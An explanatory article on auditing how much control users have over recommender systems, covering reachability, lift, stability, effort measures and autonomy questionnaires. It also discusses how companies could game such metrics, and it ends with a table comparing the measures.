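Curmei and colleagues also calculate the lift, which is the highest chance of an item being recommended that the user can achieve, divided by the chance if the user does nothing. In an invented example, a viewer's feed has room for one video, and a gossip clip currently scores one point more than a documentary. The table shows the documentary's chance of appearing, with the lift in brackets.

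| β | If she does nothing | If her ratings can put the documentary one point ahead | If her ratings can only halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% (1) | 50% (1) |
| 1 | 27% | 73% (2.7) | 38% (1.4) |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% (148) | 7.6% (11) |

At β = 0, she has a good chance of seeing the documentary but no control over whether she does. At β = 5, her control depends on whether she can get the documentary ranked above the gossip clip. The last figure shows that lift can mislead, since a documentary that became 11 times more likely would still appear less than 8% of the time.

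Curmei and colleagues found the same pattern with MovieLens data. More randomness increased the number of films that users had a better chance of getting than if the system had picked uniformly at random. Less randomness left fewer such films but gave users a high chance of getting them, and it always produced more lift.

The way a system makes its predictions also mattered. Some recommenders predict a user's rating of a film from her ratings of similar films. In this type of system, changing old ratings worked best, and rating the films at the top of the current list had little effect because those films were similar to one another. Curmei and colleagues suggest that such results could guide interface design. A service might, for example, add a sidebar inviting people to re-rate a few films from their history.

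The same system also favoured popular films whatever users did. Even when every user acted to get a given film, the correlation between a film's average rating and its chance of appearing was 0.94. The correlation was 0.57 for a model like the one in the four-video example. An auditor can use this comparison to separate what a system makes impossible from what users haven't tried.

### Several steps ahead

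A viewer who wants a different feed will usually rate more than one batch of videos. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, by Sharma and colleagues, extends reachability to several steps, in two directions.

Future reachability is the highest chance of getting an item after a number of further steps, if the user can choose any ratings but must rate whatever the system shows her next. Past reachability is the highest chance she could have had if she had given different ratings to the items the system actually showed her. It helps explain why a feed is narrow. Suppose a viewer now sees almost nothing but cat videos. The narrowness comes partly from her own choices if disliking some of those videos last month would have given her a more varied feed, but the system is responsible if no ratings would have made a difference.

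In tests on a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings, five steps gave users more reach than one. To keep the calculation manageable, Sharma and colleagues assumed, as Dean and colleagues had, that the films' numbers stayed fixed while the user's changed. Real systems retrain on everybody's behaviour, so a series of steps that works in the calculation might stop working before a user has finished it.

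Sharma and colleagues also compared auditors who had access to the model's inner workings with auditors who could only submit ratings and observe the recommendations. The second group still found ways to make items more likely to be recommended, but their methods were less effective. An outside auditor may therefore underestimate how much control users have.

### Other people's influence

A user's recommendations also depend on what other people do. Sharma and colleagues measure this with stability. They calculate how far one user's recommendations could move if another user changed their own ratings in any way. A feed is more stable if it could move less. Stability matters where people try to manipulate a recommender, for example by posting many near-identical copies of the same product.

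For most pairs of users in the MovieLens tests, the effect one user could have on the other's recommendations was close to either zero or the maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, very active users' ability to disturb other people's recommendations averaged 0.30, compared with 0.19 for moderately active users.

The paper describes the effect of randomness in three different ways. Its list of contributions says that more randomness helps stability but harms reachability, while its conclusion says the opposite. The introduction links less randomness to more stability and smaller gains in reachability. In the results, less randomness increased both lift and stability. At β = 5, many items had lifts of around 1,000, but at β = 0.8 most had lifts only slightly above 1.

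Lift and stability both get worse as randomness rises, so the experiments don't show a trade-off between them. A trade-off does appear if reachability means a user's average chance of getting an item, which Curmei and colleagues found rises with randomness, but the user doesn't control that extra chance. Stability can't keep getting worse all the way to pure randomness (β = 0), because nobody's ratings have any effect there, which makes every feed perfectly stable and leaves users unable to steer.

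In the results, the simpler type of model, which works like the four-video example, gave users more reach but less stability than a neural network that processed their ratings in order.

High stability isn't always good for users, since a service that showed everyone the same ten videos forever would be perfectly stable. Recommenders also work partly by learning from people with similar tastes, and a viewer may be glad that a stranger's five-star rating led her to a good documentary. The measure is most useful for finding cases where one account or a small group has far more influence over a person's feed than she would expect.

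### Asking people whether they feel free

A calculation can show that a viewer could change her feed, but not whether she feels that her viewing is her own choice. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes borrowing questionnaires from self-determination theory, a psychological theory developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to the theory, people do well when they can satisfy three needs:

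- autonomy, which Ryan and Deci describe as flexibility and control over processes and outcomes
- competence, or feeling capable
- relatedness, or feeling connected to other people

When these needs are met, people tend to act from their own goals and values instead of responding to rewards or demands. Deci and Ryan single out autonomy because someone can feel capable and connected while under another person's control. A viewer might be good at using an app and enjoy talking to friends on it, yet feel that the app controls how she spends her evenings.

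Varshney suggests using the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a three-part questionnaire on how well people's actions fit who they are, how much interest they take in their own experiences, and how resistant they are to control by others. The first two parts resemble Brown's volitional alignment and self-understanding. The index measures a person, but Varshney proposes averaging many users' scores to assess a system, as researchers have done with technology for older people. Designers could then train recommenders to score well on this measure.

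Varshney proposes this but doesn't test it. A person's general sense of autonomy depends on much more than a video app. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reprints a similar questionnaire, in which people rate whether they feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life" and whether they often have to do what they are told. Someone with a strict boss would score low whichever feed they used. Two services could also have different averages because they attract different people. Random assignment would solve that problem, but the effect might still be too small to detect.

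Questions about a particular technology are more likely to pick up such effects. *Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* presents a twelve-item questionnaire with three items on autonomy. Its test cases included a chatbot, a voice assistant and a social robot, but not a feed.

Recent studies have asked users of recommender systems about control, though none settles how to measure a recommender's effect on autonomy. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) used seven short statements about a feed, including "I could change direction at any time" and "I had influence over the recommendations". It also recorded how the content of each person's feed changed, so researchers could compare those changes with how much control people felt they had. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a study of short-video platforms, included a statement about being able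 to adjust one's feed to get more of the content one prefers.

The largest of these projects, *Cognitive Sovereignty*, developed a scale in five studies with 9,829 participants. The scale covers decision autonomy, critical literacy, awareness of algorithms, resilience and how well people judge when to trust a system. In an experiment with 1,200 people, those with higher scores were more likely to resist algorithmic recommendations, which suggests the scale captures something about how people respond to recommenders. But it measures the user's abilities, so people could score highly even if their platform gave them no way to change their feeds. Resistance is also an imperfect sign of autonomy, since a viewer may accept a good suggestion after thinking about it.

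A questionnaire should also distinguish losing autonomy from losing control. In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, Chen, Slade and colleagues argue that earlier research on autonomous technologies confused the two, and they develop a separate scale for each. A viewer who hands her feed to an editor she trusts gives up control of the details but may feel that the choice was fully hers. Another may control every setting and still feel that she is watching against her better judgement.

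### Routes that nobody takes

The calculated measures assume an unusually capable user. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that a user might need full knowledge of how the model works to get the highest possible chance of being recommended an item, and they describe reachability as "a necessary but not sufficient condition". A viewer has a real complaint against the system if she can't reach documentaries even with perfect knowledge, but being able to reach them doesn't mean she will.

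Suppose that in the two-video example with β = 1, she has the energy to give the right ratings on one evening in twenty, and that they affect only that evening. Her highest achievable chance of seeing the documentary is 73%, but her average chance is

0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 27% ≈ 29%

That is barely more than if she had done nothing. An auditor could report this average instead, but would then need to predict how often tired people use their controls. Curmei and colleagues avoided such predictions so that their results would describe the system and not its users. Reporting both numbers would at least show how much of a viewer's control goes unused in practice.

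Difficulty is meant to capture effort, but it can be inaccurate for the people who most need it. When a user reacts to a new item, her effort is measured as the distance between her rating and the system's prediction. Suppose a viewer has lost interest in gossip, but the system still predicts that she will give a clip 4.5 stars. An honest rating of 1 star counts as 3.5 units of effort and a false rating of 4.5 counts as none, even though the honest rating is easier to give. Dean and colleagues recognise that this measure may rely too heavily on the model, and call for alternatives. One would be to count taps or minutes.

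Reachability also treats all items alike. If a viewer can reach 99% of 10,681 films, she still can't reach about 107, which might include most of the films in her first language. She may also care less about reaching a certain documentary than about getting a feed that is half documentaries. An auditor could measure her control over the feed's mix by finding the largest share she could devote to a subject and how many actions that would take.

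### When felt control is false

People can also be wrong about how much control they have. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) warns that being aware of an algorithm "does not translate into true agency". Explanations may help a viewer understand why she sees so much gossip without giving her any way to get less of it. A viewer can also underestimate her control. If she still sees the occasional gossip clip after pressing a button that works well, she may conclude that the button does nothing.

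Another option is to measure how people use controls. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) suggests recording how often researchers who use digital archives use tools to refine their recommendations, and whether this makes them more satisfied over the long term. It acknowledges that the effectiveness of controls is inherently hard to measure. Heavy use could mean that a tool is helpful, or that it works poorly and people have to keep making the same adjustments.

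An experiment could test whether a questionnaire measures real control or only the feeling of it. A platform could randomly give some people a slider that changes the share of documentaries in their feed and others an identical slider that does nothing, then ask everyone after a month how much control they felt they had. If both groups felt equally in control, the questionnaire would be measuring the presence of a slider. If only the people with the working slider felt in control, their answers would be better evidence of real control. The platform would have to tell participants in advance that some sliders might not work, which could make everyone more suspicious of the sliders.

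### Raising the score without helping the user

A company that has to report a measure has a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. In the four-video example, it could raise availability from 75% to 100% by deleting video D.

A subtler method follows from a proof by Curmei and colleagues. They show that a designer can make every item reachable without changing any current prediction, by adding one more number to each list. The designer chooses the extra numbers so that all the items lie at the same distance from zero:

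| Video | Old numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| D | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 1.39) |

Every existing viewer gets a 0 as her third number, so all the scores stay the same. But D is now at a corner of the hull. D would score about 2 for a viewer at (0.2, 0.2, 1.39), while A and B would each score 1.59.

Curmei and colleagues welcome this result because it proves that a system can make everything reachable without becoming less accurate. New ratings could also now move a viewer towards D, so the change isn't purely cosmetic. But the third number doesn't correspond to any taste found in the data, and the proof allows any number as a rating, even one far outside a five-star scale. A company could truthfully announce that all its videos had become reachable while everyone's feed stayed the same. Dean and colleagues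 warned that an analysis whose costs don't match real behaviour may lend "an appearance of fairness without substance".

Questionnaires are at least as easy to game. A company could survey people just after they use a popular control, or add a label such as "chosen by you" to recommendations it would have made anyway. To make gaming harder, a regulator could itself choose the items, users and time of the survey, and keep them secret until the test. It could also require companies to report calculated and felt control together, since a change that improves only one deserves a closer look.

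The table compares the measures of user control with two related tools: audits of platform buttons and the safe-shift scores that Carroll and colleagues used to limit a system's influence.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-to-exit | Past ratings and the categories of items | Slow declines in a revealed preference | Whether the person or the system was slow, and people who never get out |
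| Button audits | Volunteers or automated accounts | How much a control changes a feed | Whether people find the control and keep using it |
| Reachability, recourse and availability | The scoring model and a list of permitted actions | Items that a user, or every user, has no way to get | Effort, and items dropped before scoring |
| Difficulty | The same, plus a cost for each action | Users for whom most items are far away | The real effort of someone whose taste has changed |
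| Highest achievable chance and lift | The same as reachability, plus the rule for picking items | How far the best possible actions would help | How likely anyone is to take those actions |
| Past and future reachability | A way to replay or continue a user's history | Whether several steps can change a feed | Changes when the system retrains on everyone |
| Stability | A way to change one user's ratings and observe another's feed | Accounts with unusual influence over other people | Whether that influence is welcome |
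| Autonomy and control questionnaires | Honest answers, ideally from randomly assigned groups | How free or in control people feel | Control that is false, or that people haven't noticed |
| Safe-shift scores | A model of users' preferences and a baseline | How far a system moves people from the baseline | Whether they wanted to change, and whether they could steer |
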